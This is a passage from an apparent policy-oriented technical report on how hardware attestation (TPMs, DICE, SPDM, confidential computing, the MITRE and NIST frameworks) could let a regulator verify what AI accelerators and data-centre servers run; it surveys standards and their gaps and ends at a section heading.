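Fuses hold the secret even when the power is off, and an attacker with a good microscope can look for it there. A physically unclonable function (PUF) recomputes the secret at every start instead of storing it. It does this by measuring small random differences between transistors, such as which way each memory cell settles at power-up. ISO/IEC 20897-1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Physically unclonable functions — Part 1* (2020), covers the use of PUFs to generate keys and to identify and authenticate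 devices. It sets requirements for steadiness (the same chip gives the same answer each time), randomness, uniqueness and tamper-resistance. It also requires that nobody be able to build a second chip that gives the same answers, or a mathematical model that predicts them. Under Part 2 (2022), laboratories inspect the reasoning behind the design and compare statistics from a batch of PUFs with set thresholds. ISO has marked Part 1 for revision and opened a project to replace it. Ruiloba Portilla considers the security and cost of hard-to-copy chip identifiers, including PUFs, to be open questions.

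### How a register accumulates measurements

A genuine chip can run doctored firmware, so the hardware must also record what it loaded, for instance in a register of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A toy version of the register's update rule shows why software cannot falsify the record. In this version, the register holds two digits, and the "hash" joins the old value and the new measurement into a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

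| Stage | Measurement | Joined number | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | | | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Bootloader | 58 | 4158 | 84 |
| Kernel | 23 | 8423 | 81 |

The TPM signs the final value, 81, and the server sends it with a log of the measurements, which are 41, 58 and 23. The verifier repeats the arithmetic on the log. If it also gets 81, it accepts the log and compares each entry with a known good value. The server can keep the log in unprotected memory because an edited log would produce a different final value. For example, putting the entries in the order 41, 23, 58 gives 11.

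If the operator installs a doctored bootloader, which measures 59, the register goes to 85. The usual kernel then takes it to 84, so the clean log no longer matches. In the toy example, the doctored bootloader can get around this by adding an invented measurement of 20, which takes the register from 85 to 81, and then sending the clean log. With SHA-256 in place of the remainder, finding such a number would take about 2^256 attempts.

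The TPM signs its registers with an attestation key that cannot be used to sign a register report from outside the TPM. Without that restriction, malicious software could write a false report and have the TPM sign it. But boot measurements date from the last restart, so a server that last restarted in February would report the same ones throughout March. Ruiloba Portilla describes a partial remedy, a "dynamic" root of trust that can start a new chain of measurements while the machine is running.

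ISO and IEC publish the TPM specification as ISO/IEC 11889, in four parts. The text originates with the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, whose own *TPM 2.0 Library* reached version 185 in March 2026. The current edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library — Part 1* (2015) went into review in April 2026, and the project for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module Library — Part 3* has a committee draft ready to become a draft International Standard. Until an update that TCG announced in *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), users had no cryptographic way to check which firmware the TPM itself was running. The 2015 ISO/IEC edition lacks this check, so anyone who relies on it has to take the TPM's firmware on trust.

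The standard also doesn't specify how hard a TPM must be to break, since its scope statement excludes any specific assurance level (ISO/IEC, 2015). A modest physical attack can therefore extract the keys from a TPM that conforms to every command in ISO/IEC 11889.

### Layered identity

The TPM usually sits on the server's main board, where it records the software that starts the central processor. An accelerator has its own small processors and firmware, and the TPM has no information about them unless software on the server requests it. The TCG designed its Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for components with no room for a TPM. DICE makes a device's keys depend on both its firmware and its secret.

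Call the fused secret S, and let HMAC be a hash that also takes a secret key. Unchangeable code in the chip measures the first layer of firmware, F₀, and computes

C₀ = HMAC(S, H(F₀)).

It then blocks access to S until the next restart and passes C₀ to F₀. F₀ measures the next layer, F₁, and computes C₁ = HMAC(C₀, H(F₁)). It derives a key pair for F₁ from C₁ and signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of F₁. It then erases C₀ and hands control to F₁. If anyone alters F₀, C₀ changes, and so does every key derived from it. The altered device can still sign, but its signatures no longer match the certificate that the maker issued in the factory.

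Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, is a working example. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one certificate in the card's chain contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The key at the end of the chain signs the card's measurements. The card follows an early TCG draft and puts these hashes in a certificate field that TCG has reserved for a different structure, so a verifier written strictly to the reserved meaning would misread them. Small discrepancies like this are a reason for a regulator to name an exact edition, but DICE has no ISO edition.

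### How a server questions its accelerator

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component in a machine request another's certificate and measurements. It comes from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. When a server checks an accelerator, the exchange runs roughly as follows.

1. The two agree on a protocol version and on the algorithms they will use.
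2. The server requests the accelerator's certificate chain, or only a hash of it if it already holds a copy.
3. The server sends a random challenge. The accelerator signs a hash of the conversation so far, including step 1, so that nobody between them can have quietly steered them to a weaker algorithm.
4. The server requests measurements with a fresh random number. The accelerator returns numbered blocks, each with the hash of a firmware stage or of a configuration setting, and signs them.
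5. If both sides support it, they agree on a session key and encrypt what follows.

*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, describes the same steps for the company's graphics processors (GPUs). The driver passes the request to a security-relevant controller on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The developer had read the source code of Nvidia's attestation tools and still had to ask what the driver measurement covers. A regulator who accepted a matching hash would need to know this too.

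ISO and IEC published SPDM as a standard on 3 February 2026, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (ISO/IEC 25706). Their joint committee, JTC 1, adopted DMTF's finished text by a procedure for outside specifications. The adopted version is 1.3.1 (DMTF, 2026). According to Nvidia, its network and switch chips, including the NVLink 6 switch that connects accelerators to each other, use SPDM 1.1. A licence that simply required "attestation under ISO/IEC 25706" would therefore leave it unclear whether those chips comply. BSI, the British standards body, summarises SPDM as supplying information for enforcing a policy and leaving the policy decisions to others.

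### What the other NIST and ISO documents cover

NIST SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), covers protection, detection and recovery. A device should accept only authenticated firmware updates, check its firmware for corruption before using it, and restore a good copy if the check fails. A device could do all of this for its owner without an attestation key, and so have no way to prove to an outsider what firmware it runs.

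The IR 8320 series, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, is closer to what a regulator needs. Its main report (2022) describes a remote attestation service as a separate layer. According to Ruiloba Portilla's summary, such a service collects integrity measurements from thousands of servers and enforces a policy across all of them. IR 8320A (2021) describes a prototype that places software containers only on servers with approved measurements. It can also restrict them to servers with a particular "asset tag", a label for properties such as location. The administrator assigns the tag, so it helps a company control its own machines but does little for a regulator who doubts the administrator. Parts C and D appeared as drafts in 2022 and 2023, and the 2026 draft of part E extends the series to AI workloads. All of these are reports and contain no requirements that a laboratory could test.

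SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), deals with tampering between the factory and the customer. The manufacturer signs a list of the machine's components and ties it to the machine's TPM. On delivery, the customer runs software that compares the components present with the list, and can repeat the check during use. This would expose a part swapped in transit. The list could also give a regulator a starting inventory for the example site, if server makers included each accelerator's certificate in it. A serial number alone would be weaker, because a substitute part could report the original's number.

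ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Requirements for establishing virtualized roots of trust* (27070, 2021) covers rented machines. A cloud server may host dozens of virtual machines, which together need more than one physical TPM can provide. The standard gives each virtual machine a software copy of a TPM and links the copy to the physical one. A manager must keep a one-to-one match between virtual machines and their TPMs. When a virtual machine moves to another server, only one copy may remain active, because otherwise two machines could sign under the same identity. These rules are precise, but some of the requirements for the physical module are so general that two laboratories could test them differently. One reads, in full, "Ensure the security of a TM itself", where TM means the trusted module. ISO/IEC 27071, a standard on trusted connections between devices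 and services, relies on 27070 for its roots of trust (ISO/IEC, 2023), so it inherits these vague requirements.

Few of these documents mention accelerators.

| Document | Edition | Hardware it addresses | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-193 | 2018 | Devices with firmware in a PC or server | Names graphics processors in a list of such devices |
| NIST IR 8320 | 2022 | Servers for cloud and edge computing | No separate treatment until draft part E |
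| NIST SP 1800-34 | 2022 | Laptops and servers | None among the prototypes |
| ISO/IEC 11889 | 2015, in revision | The TPM | None |
| ISO/IEC 27070 | 2021 | Power supply, trusted module, start-up firmware and CPU | None in its list of hardware |
| ISO/IEC 20897 | 2020 and 2022 | Any chip with a PUF | No specific provisions |
| ISO/IEC 25706 | 2026 | Any component that supports SPDM | Usable, with no specific provisions |

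Generic wording is mostly an advantage for checking identity and firmware, since an accelerator can answer an SPDM request just as a network card does. But no document in the table specifies which of an accelerator's many firmware components must appear in the measurements, so a maker could leave one out and still conform.

### Who publishes the expected values

The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which in practice come from the chip maker. Nvidia runs a public service, described on an IETF wiki page, that lists separate manifests for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network card firmware and switch firmware. Each manifest is a signed file of expected hashes in one of two formats. The older is the software identification (SWID) tag, an ISO/IEC standard (19770-2). The newer is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which the IETF is still drafting. A CoRIM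 contains one or more modules, each with reference claims about a device's hardware and firmware, in a compact binary encoding.

The manifest needs its own trust chain, because an operator who could substitute a manifest could make any firmware look correct. Nvidia uses a three-level chain for its CoRIM files, with a root, an intermediate authority for each product and a signing certificate. Its network products follow draft 06 of CoRIM, and Nvidia warns that this may change once the IETF finishes the specification.

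Nvidia also offers to do the comparison. For a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, Intel describes two independent verifiers. Intel's service checks the processor, and Nvidia's checks the GPU against Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia therefore certifies the GPU's key, supplies the reference values and judges the result. A regulator could run its own verifier, since the manifests are public, but it would still be comparing Nvidia's measurements with Nvidia's list. A match shows that Nvidia released the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. An old release with a known vulnerability still matches its manifest, so the regulator would need its own list of minimum versions.

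### Withdrawing trust

When a key leaks or a firmware version turns out to be unsafe, the maker revokes the relevant certificate. Verifiers can check a certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the issuer's server signs an answer of good, revoked or unknown. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results for a GPU include the status of the certificates behind the driver manifest, any reason for revocation, and whether the answer contained the verifier's own random number. Checking for that number stops an operator from replaying a "good" answer signed before the revocation. The policy must also specify how verifiers treat "unknown", because an operator who could block the status server might otherwise keep a revoked certificate in use.

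If one chip's key leaks, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate, but if a design flaw exposes the keys of a whole product line, revoking every certificate also disables attestation for honest owners. At the example site, this could affect 10,000 accelerators in one day, and the regulator would have to choose between accepting doubtful evidence and halting the site.

Firmware flaws are easier to repair, as long as the chip blocks downgrades. Otherwise the operator could reinstall the flawed version, steal the secrets it exposes and then update again. Chips commonly prevent this with a counter, stored in fuses, that can only increase. DICE adds some protection, because the certificates for each upper firmware version's keys contain that version's hash, so a verifier can reject keys stolen from a flawed version. But if the flaw exposes C₀, the lowest layer's secret, the operator can compute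 the keys for every later version of the layers above it.

Revoking a certificate also casts doubt on evidence signed before the revocation. Suppose the maker revokes a chip's certificate on 20 March because someone extracted its key at an unknown earlier date. Evidence dated 5 March may be genuine or a backdated forgery. It is useful only if the verifier received it on 5 March or an independent party timestamped it that day, and even then the key may already have been stolen. For the example claim, a regulator would want evidence to arrive throughout March rather than all at once in April.

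### Keys that must outlast elliptic curves

Most attestation keys today use elliptic-curve signatures. A large enough quantum computer could compute a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate, and anyone who had such a computer could then forge evidence for that chip. Nobody has built one yet, but an accelerator sold in 2026 may still be in use in the mid-2030s, and NIST proposed in a 2024 draft (IR 8547) to disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

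NIST has standardised three families of signatures to replace those vulnerable to quantum attack, but much of a chip, unlike software, cannot switch algorithms through an update. The public key used to check the first firmware at start-up is in read-only memory and cannot be replaced. The maker could derive a new key pair for the device from the same fused secret, since hashes largely withstand quantum attack, but it would then have to certify the new public key when the chip is already in a customer's building.

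| Document | Signature | Signature size | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 204 (2024) | ML-DSA, based on lattice problems | 4,627 bytes at the highest level | Frequent signing by devices |
| FIPS 205 (2024) | SLH-DSA, based only on hashes | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | Rare signatures that must last |
| SP 800-208 (2020) | LMS and XMSS, hash-based with a counter | Depends on the settings | Firmware signing by the maker |

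An elliptic-curve signature on the common P-384 curve takes 96 bytes. ML-DSA signatures are larger, but this is hardly a problem for the verifier, because one from each of 10,000 accelerators comes to 46 megabytes in total. It is more of a problem for the small security controllers inside chips, which have little memory. The drawback of LMS and XMSS is that each private key consists of a fixed number of one-time keys, and an attacker who sees two signatures from the same one-time key may be able to forge more. A maker that signs a few firmware releases a year from a guarded machine can keep track of which keys it has used, but an accelerator that signs every hour and sometimes loses power is much more likely to reuse one.

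The SPDM and TPM specifications have recently added post-quantum signatures. DMTF published SPDM 1.4 in May 2025, and *Post-quantum security in platform management*, a page by PQShield, which sells post-quantum security products, describes it as the first version with post-quantum support. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists ML-DSA and SLH-DSA among the supported algorithms. Version 1.4 also keeps a separate bank of certificates for each signing algorithm, so one device can hold an elliptic-curve chain for old verifiers and an ML-DSA chain for new ones (Hilland and Henning, *Updates On SPDM Specifications*, 2025). The ISO edition of SPDM stops at 1.3.1 and lacks these features. Version 185 of the TPM specification added support for ML-DSA attestation keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). IEEE's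 *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA*, a project to amend the standard for device identity certificates, expects many governments to require post-quantum identities in procurement.

Products are further behind. In December, Nvidia (2025) listed SHA-384 and P-384 for its network devices, but no post-quantum algorithms. In August 2026 the TCG published *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) to help buyers avoid TPMs that are advertised as compliant but lack the full set of capabilities. An accelerator bought now could therefore still be in use when NIST stops accepting its key, so a regulator setting up a scheme would do well to ask makers how they plan to re-certify chips already deployed.

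### What NIST's workshop asked for

NIST took up hardware standards as a whole at a workshop in January 2026 with people from industry, universities and government. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, published as IR 8615 on 1 September, summarise the outcome. NIST's announcement gives five priorities:

- unified standards and governance, with common terms, interoperable trust models, tiers of assurance, and guidance for new technologies such as AI hardware and post-quantum cryptography;
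- security, provenance and traceability throughout a chip's life, through cryptographic identities, attestation and lists of software components;
- stronger supply chains, with economic incentives such as procurement requirements and pilot programmes;
- verification that scales, including formal methods, standardised testing and analysis with the help of AI;
- training and collaboration between industry, universities, government and standards bodies.

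The first two priorities correspond closely to what is missing for accelerators. A shared trust model could name the firmware components that an accelerator must measure, and tiers of assurance could add the strength requirement that ISO/IEC 11889 omits. But IR 8615 records what participants recommended, and NIST's announcement includes no draft standard or date for any of the five priorities. The third could take effect sooner, because a government that buys accelerators can require SPDM 1.4 and ML-DSA in a purchase contract without waiting for a new standard.

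## What a server or a cluster can prove about what it runs

The third premise of the example claim needs evidence of which model the server has loaded and which program is using it. An accelerator's certificate and firmware do not provide that evidence, even after a verifier has accepted them. Among NIST's documents, the draft IR 8320E comes closest to providing it. In it, Bartock and colleagues build a small system that keeps an AI model encrypted until its machine has passed attestation.

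### Releasing a key to an attested machine

Bartock and colleagues rent one virtual machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It runs as a "trust domain", Intel's name for a virtual machine protected by its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The model, a small file, estimates a patient's risk of diabetes.

Intel calls the signed evidence from such a machine a "quote". As the processor builds the trust domain, it hashes the initial contents of the domain's memory. Four more registers follow the same append-only rule as a TPM's, so later start-up stages can add their own hashes. The quote contains all these values, the version of the firmware that enforces the isolation, and a short field that software inside the trust domain can fill with any data. A chain of certificates links the quote's signature to Intel. Releasing the model's key then takes six steps.

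1. The workload, meaning the program that will run the model, generates an RSA key pair. It keeps the private key and ties the public key to its quote through the free field.
2. Intel Trust Authority, an online service that acts as the verifier, evaluates the quote and returns a signed token that includes the public key.
3. The workload sends the token to a key broker, another Intel product, and requests the model's decryption key.
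4. The broker compares the token with its key-release policy. If every value matches, it asks a key management system for the key, and that system applies a policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the model's key with a newly made symmetric key, encrypts the symmetric key with the workload's public key, and returns both.
6. The workload recovers the model's key, decrypts the model and runs it.

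The public key in step 1 makes a stolen token useless, because the broker encrypts its reply so that only the workload holding the private key can read it.

The demonstration script sends the model eight values for one sample patient, receives a high-risk rating, and clears the decrypted model from memory. The run uses every message in the chain once, on a single virtual machine without an accelerator.

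Bartock and colleagues describe key-release policies that require a particular software hash, but the policy in their demonstration effectively checks only that the token comes from a TDX machine. Any trust domain that can reach the broker with a valid Intel token gets the key, whatever code it runs. According to the accompanying text, the policy also requires up-to-date firmware, but the policy file sets that check to false, so a machine with a known firmware flaw would get the key too. Both faults are easy to fix in a production system, but a regulator who used the published policy as a template would be approving a type of processor, not a workload. The draft also labels the exchange "passport" in one place and "background check" in another. In the vocabulary of Birkholz and colleagues it is a passport, because the workload itself collects the result and shows it to the broker.

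Intel makes the processor, certifies its key and runs the verifier. It also wrote the broker and employs one of the draft's three authors. The demonstration's settings allow the broker to run on the same virtual machine as the workload. Bartock and colleagues present this setup as one possible arrangement. Their prototype shows that the messages are compatible, but it doesn't test whether independent parties could fill the separate roles.

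A released key shows a regulator only that some machine met the policy at one moment, not whether the machine then ran the model, how often, or for whom. Key release is also designed for model owners who distrust the machine's operator. A hospital, for example, can use it to keep a cloud provider from reading its model. But a developer that runs its own model on its own accelerators already has an unencrypted copy and can bypass the broker. Key release would be more useful where a developer licenses its model to other companies' data centres, because the developer could withhold the key from any machine that the regulator had not approved.

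### Adding an accelerator

The trust domain hashes in NIST's demonstration would not cover an accelerator's memory or firmware. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100 and its successors, offer a confidential mode to close this gap. In this mode, the GPU isolates its memory from the rest of the server, and the driver inside the trust domain uses the SPDM exchange to open an encrypted session with the GPU before sending any data.

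The most detailed public guidance on combining CPU and GPU evidence is *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a review draft for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It says a verifier should expect a GPU to report its hardware model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its confidential mode is on. None of these identifies the weights in the GPU's memory or the program on its cores, so a GPU that serves an approved chatbot and one that trains an unlicensed model could return identical reports. Evidence about the job has to come from the CPU side, where measured software in the trust domain loads the model and gives the GPU its work.

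The verifier therefore has to know that the two reports belong together. Suppose the server's public key is pk and the verifier's random number is n. The CPU could sign

H(pk ‖ n)

and the GPU could sign

H("GPU" ‖ pk ‖ n).

Spina and colleagues ask only that the GPU's value be a fixed function of the same inputs, so that the verifier can compute it independently. If the CPU and GPU used unrelated random numbers, an operator could attach an old GPU report from one server to a CPU quote from another.

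The rule prevents replay of old reports, but an operator could still have a genuine GPU elsewhere sign the required value and send the actual work to an ordinary GPU. The driver can prevent this. If it sends data only to a GPU that has completed an encrypted session under that GPU's certified key, and the verifier recognises the driver's hash in the CPU evidence, then the GPU in the report is the one that received the data. Linking the CPU and GPU evidence therefore depends on measuring software. The MITRE framework collects such measurements in a separate layer, which a deployment may leave switched off.

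Spina and colleagues mark their whole GPU section as informative because the technology is still changing and differs between vendors. The section uses the word "must", but a product could ignore the section and still conform.

They also sort evidence by whom the relying party has to trust. Evidence is "Type A" if its certificates lead straight to the chip maker's public root, "Type B" if a cloud provider's service sits in between, and "Type C" if the chip maker itself runs such a service. One server may produce Type A evidence for its CPU and Type C for its GPU. The token in NIST's demonstration is Type C, because Intel Trust Authority issues it. A relying party that accepts only Type A would have to reject that token and check the underlying quote.

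A regulator that sends test questions to a chatbot can also use the server's public key, pk, to check that the attested server produced the answers. The evidence contains pk, so the regulator can compare it with the key that secures its connection. However, many services place a load balancer in front of their servers, and if it decrypts incoming traffic, the regulator sees the load balancer's key instead. Spina and colleagues recommend either load balancers that pass the encrypted traffic through without decrypting it, or a second encrypted channel inside the first that runs all the way to the server.

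The framework's handling of model weights is less suitable for a regulator. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at start-up too slow. They rely instead on authenticated encryption, which adds a short tag to the encrypted data so that decryption fails if anyone has altered them. They regard this as equivalent to hashing, which is right if the threat is a cloud provider without the key. But whoever holds the key can encrypt a different model with a valid tag. The framework also records a digest of the encrypted file, but encrypting the same model twice normally gives two different files, so the digest will not match a registry that lists the hashes of unencrypted models. Somebody would have to attest that the digest and the registered hash belong to the same model, much as the enclave of Schnabl and colleagues signs the hashes of an original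 and a compressed model as a pair.

### From one server to a cluster

AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so the example site would have about 1,250 servers. Under the MITRE framework, each GPU produces its own report, and one failed report fails the whole server. Eight good reports show that eight GPUs are genuine and in the right mode, but not whether those GPUs worked on the same job or which other servers took part.

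Large jobs depend on the links between machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the NIST draft SP 800-239, describes two kinds of link inside a data centre. NVLink joins accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join racks. The draft also describes training across several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train one model together almost in real time.

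Claims about whether confidential computing extends over several GPUs conflict, largely because they concern different products and links. According to Nvidia, a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs can assign all of them to one trust domain and encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVLink traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. The Blackwell generation adds NVLink encryption. For the later Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack whose 72 GPUs work as one unit, Nvidia advertises protection across all the rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections. At 72 GPUs per rack, the example site would have about 139 racks, and this protection would end at the edge of each one.

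Encrypting a link keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but to describe a job, a verifier also needs to know which machines were at the two ends. One verifier can appraise each server once and issue it a short-lived certificate that the others accept. This takes far fewer checks than having every server check every other directly, since 1,250 servers form 780,625 pairs. Spina and colleagues describe such a scheme using SPIFFE, an existing system for identifying services. A server that fails attestation cannot renew its certificate. They suggest a certificate lifetime of at most two to three times the attestation interval, which is two to three minutes at their default.

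The scheme is for connections between ordinary network services, but training traffic often takes another route. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI clusters rely on remote direct memory access, in which a network card moves data directly into another machine's memory, largely without involving its operating system. The attested certificates protect only the connections that software opens with them, so they don't cover this traffic unless the network cards enforce the same membership.

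A regulator would also need a record that ties the servers to a job. The job's coordinator could sign a list of the participating servers' keys, and each server could include the hash of that list in its own evidence. The list would change often. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly in the largest AI data centres, and operators replace failed machines while the job continues. Each replacement would produce a new version of the list, and the verifier would have to follow the versions from the start of the run to the end.

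Frequent failures also make automatic penalties disruptive. The MITRE framework withdraws trust from a server as soon as one GPU fails attestation, and recommends that the server then lose access to its decryption keys. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed node can halt a training run of several weeks. An operator would be reluctant to let a faulty report do the same. A regulator reviewing a past month can do so without stopping the machine, as long as it has a reliable record that the report failed and an explanation.

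### Why start-up evidence goes stale

A quote with a fresh nonce can still contain old measurements. If someone uses a flaw in the operating system to alter a server's kernel in memory, later quotes will still contain the hashes from start-up. Model weights can also change in memory. Guo and Tomlinson cite a 2025 attack called GPUHammer, in which a program disturbs neighbouring cells of a GPU's memory until bits flip and a model's accuracy falls sharply. The weights file on disk would still have the approved hash.

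More frequent reports solve only part of this. The registers in a TPM or a trust domain accumulate measurements, so any report covers every file the machine has measured since it started, including files it has since closed. The registers cannot reveal anything the machine never measured, however often the verifier requests a report. Frequent checks are useful for detecting restarts and for monitoring conditions that the registers don't record, such as the current state of the kernel, running processes and open network connections.

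The example site would produce 7.44 million reports in March if each accelerator reported once an hour, and 446 million if each reported once a minute. Sending all the evidence to a regulator at that rate would be impractical, particularly since a check of kernel memory may examine gigabytes of data each time.

The MITRE framework avoids this by appraising the evidence inside the server. A gatherer in the trusted execution environment collects measurements, an appraiser in the same environment compares them with reference values, and a publisher sends out only the signed result. One result per server per minute adds up to 55.8 million results in March. At the largest ML-DSA signature size, their signatures would take up 258 gigabytes, which is easy to store. The operator also keeps its process lists and kernel memory private. However, the regulator cannot repeat the appraisal and has to know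 the appraiser's configuration. Spina and colleagues therefore recommend including a hash of the appraiser's policy in the evidence.

The evidence falls into three layers, which a deployment can adopt one at a time.

| Layer | What it checks | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Hardware report, firmware versions, debugging switched off | Mainly at start-up | Pass or fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, software containers and models | At start-up and when a container starts or changes | Pass or fail |
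| Runtime | Kernel tables and modules, new processes, outgoing connections, patterns of system calls | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

Each result includes a counter that only rises, and the relying party rejects any number it has already seen. If no evidence arrives for two intervals, or two minutes at the default setting, the server loses its trusted status. After a restart, the counter resets and the server has to repeat the whole attestation. The relying party can also demand an extra check at any time.

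Several of the framework's seven AI controls cover items that a workload manifest would need: the model's weights and its publisher's signature, the configuration files of safety filters, and the external data sources that a model may consult. One compares an inference program's behaviour with an expected profile. None identifies a training run, counts its operations or records its data, so a regulator that wanted to enforce a limit on training would have to add its own controls.

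The framework's two levels of reference values would help here. The platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and monitoring software, and the customer cannot override them, which protects against a dishonest administrator on the customer's staff. A regulator's approved list could be set at that upper level. At present, though, the application's operator sets the policy for the runtime layer, including which processes to allow. The operator may also build a behavioural profile by observing the workload in a "learn mode", which logs deviations without acting on them. If the operator ran a prohibited job during that period, the profile would treat the job as normal.

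Even with a well-chosen policy, the runtime checks cover the CPU's software much more closely than the GPU's work. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that scripts in languages such as Python may escape measurement, the same weakness that made a hash of a Python environment uninformative. They also say that evidence about GPU behaviour, such as patterns of memory access, depends on vendors' telemetry and has no standard yet. An approved server process might be able to load a training script and give the GPU new work without starting a process, opening a connection or altering a kernel table. Its system calls might differ from the profile, but Spina and colleagues warn that an adversary who stays within the profile will go unnoticed.

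There is little evidence of how well the design works in practice. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) lists validation of the defences against a working implementation as future work. It covers attacks by the cloud's host software or a dishonest insider, and leaves physical attacks to the provider's own security. Thomas (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, measured a performance overhead of about 1.3% for a related system, and repeated the exercise with AMD's confidential computing hardware. The result is encouraging, but Thomas tested neither the MITRE framework nor a GPU cluster. The two companies that wrote the framework with MITRE have a commercial interest in its contents. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the page accompanying the release, Fr0ntierX develops a confidential computing platform and Invary sells technology for checking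 the kernel at runtime.

Comments on version 0.9.6 closed on 31 August 2026. The documents include a method for turning attestation results into signed statements that a server meets a given control, such as one in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. A failed check cancels the statements immediately. A regulator could write its own control, for instance that a server loads only registered models, and receive statements about it in the same form. MITRE's *Annex A Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) states that the mapping is not a certification, so someone else would have to accept the statements as proof of compliance.

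### Formats for the evidence

A regulator that receives results from several makers' hardware needs them in one format. The most mature candidate is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in 2025. An EAT is a signed set of claims, in either JSON or a compact binary encoding. RFC 9711 defines claims for the verifier's random number, the device's identity, the hardware model, the software measurements and whether debugging is off. It also allows nested tokens, so one server at the example site could send an outer token for its CPU and software with eight inner ones for its GPUs. The MITRE framework uses EAT for platform evidence, and Nvidia's attestation service issues its results as EATs.

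The standard leaves many choices open, and each field of use is expected to write a "profile" that fixes which claims a token must contain. It has no claims for the hash of a model, the type of job or the number of operations. Two makers could therefore both issue valid EATs, one with the model's hash in a private claim and the other without the hash. A profile for AI workloads could settle this without a new format, but it would need definitions of training, inference and lineage, which no standard yet supplies.

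Other groups are working on related problems. *Remote Posture Assessment for Systems, Containers, and Applications at Scale* (Moriarty, Wiseman and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a single attestation result for a set of checks defined by an outside body. If a regulator defined the checks, a server with 200 required settings would return one signed result instead of 200 pieces of evidence. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) describes architectural patterns and deployment, but it is a release candidate, and its cover warns readers not to design products from it.

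Two further efforts are TRACE, at the Linux Foundation, and the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest's public tests use synthetic evidence, so they can show that software reads and checks the format correctly, but not that any accelerator on sale can produce the evidence.

ISO/IEC 27070, on virtual roots of trust, and ISO/IEC 25706, on SPDM, cover some of the underlying components. Neither specifies evidence about a model or a job, so a regulator who required both would still have to name a format for that evidence.

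### What NIST's draft on AI data centres requires

SP 800-239 would be a natural place for NIST to require attestation of accelerators, because it covers the computing environment of data centres that train and serve AI models. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory wrote it with CAISI. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to a separate effort.

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats. They focus particularly on the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when the operating system is not running. The controller can install firmware and change start-up settings. They recommend hardware roots of trust as an effective defence against such attacks, and confidential computing to protect data even from the data centre's own operators.

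The draft does not connect either technology to a report that an outsider could check, so an owner who follows it may be no better able to prove what their hardware runs than one with only secure boot. Guo and Tomlinson list measures that help reduce threats, but they set no requirements that an auditor could test and do not require attestation.

The closest they come to one is a short passage on "verification-by-design". It recommends that operators build testing, monitoring and compliance checks into a data centre from the earliest stages, so that they can offer continuous, real-time results. The stated aim is to build trust among users, operators and exporters. The passage does not specify what the results should contain, who should sign them or how often they should appear, so an operator could satisfy it with a dashboard that its own software fills in.

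Elsewhere Guo and Tomlinson observe that auditors usually rely on snapshots, which suit AI systems badly because models and data change all the time. They call for automated logging wherever data are handled, and for custody records that follow data from arrival to their influence on a model's weights, which comes close to what a regulator would want. Under SP 800-239, however, the operator's own systems may write the log, whereas the training evidence of Chantasantitam and colleagues is signed with a processor's key.

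On 24 August 2026, NIST's page for SP 800-239 listed only the draft of 27 July, with comments due by 25 September, and its page for IR 8320E showed only the May draft. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that no established standards exist for the security of AI data centres, and offer their analysis as a basis for guidelines that NIST has yet to write. Those guidelines could still require verification-by-design, for instance by specifying an EAT profile and a reporting interval.

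## Whether the evidence can be trusted when the operator is the suspect

A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine wants protection from the cloud company's administrators and from anyone who hacks the administrators' accounts. The hospital chooses the software inside the TEE, so the threat comes from outside. A regulator suspects the operator itself, which at the example site owns the accelerators, can open them at leisure, and may also have written the software inside the TEE. The fourth premise, that the owner cannot forge the evidence, therefore requires hardware that withstands attacks by its owner, and cloud customers have given chip makers little reason to build that.

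### What the chip makers promise

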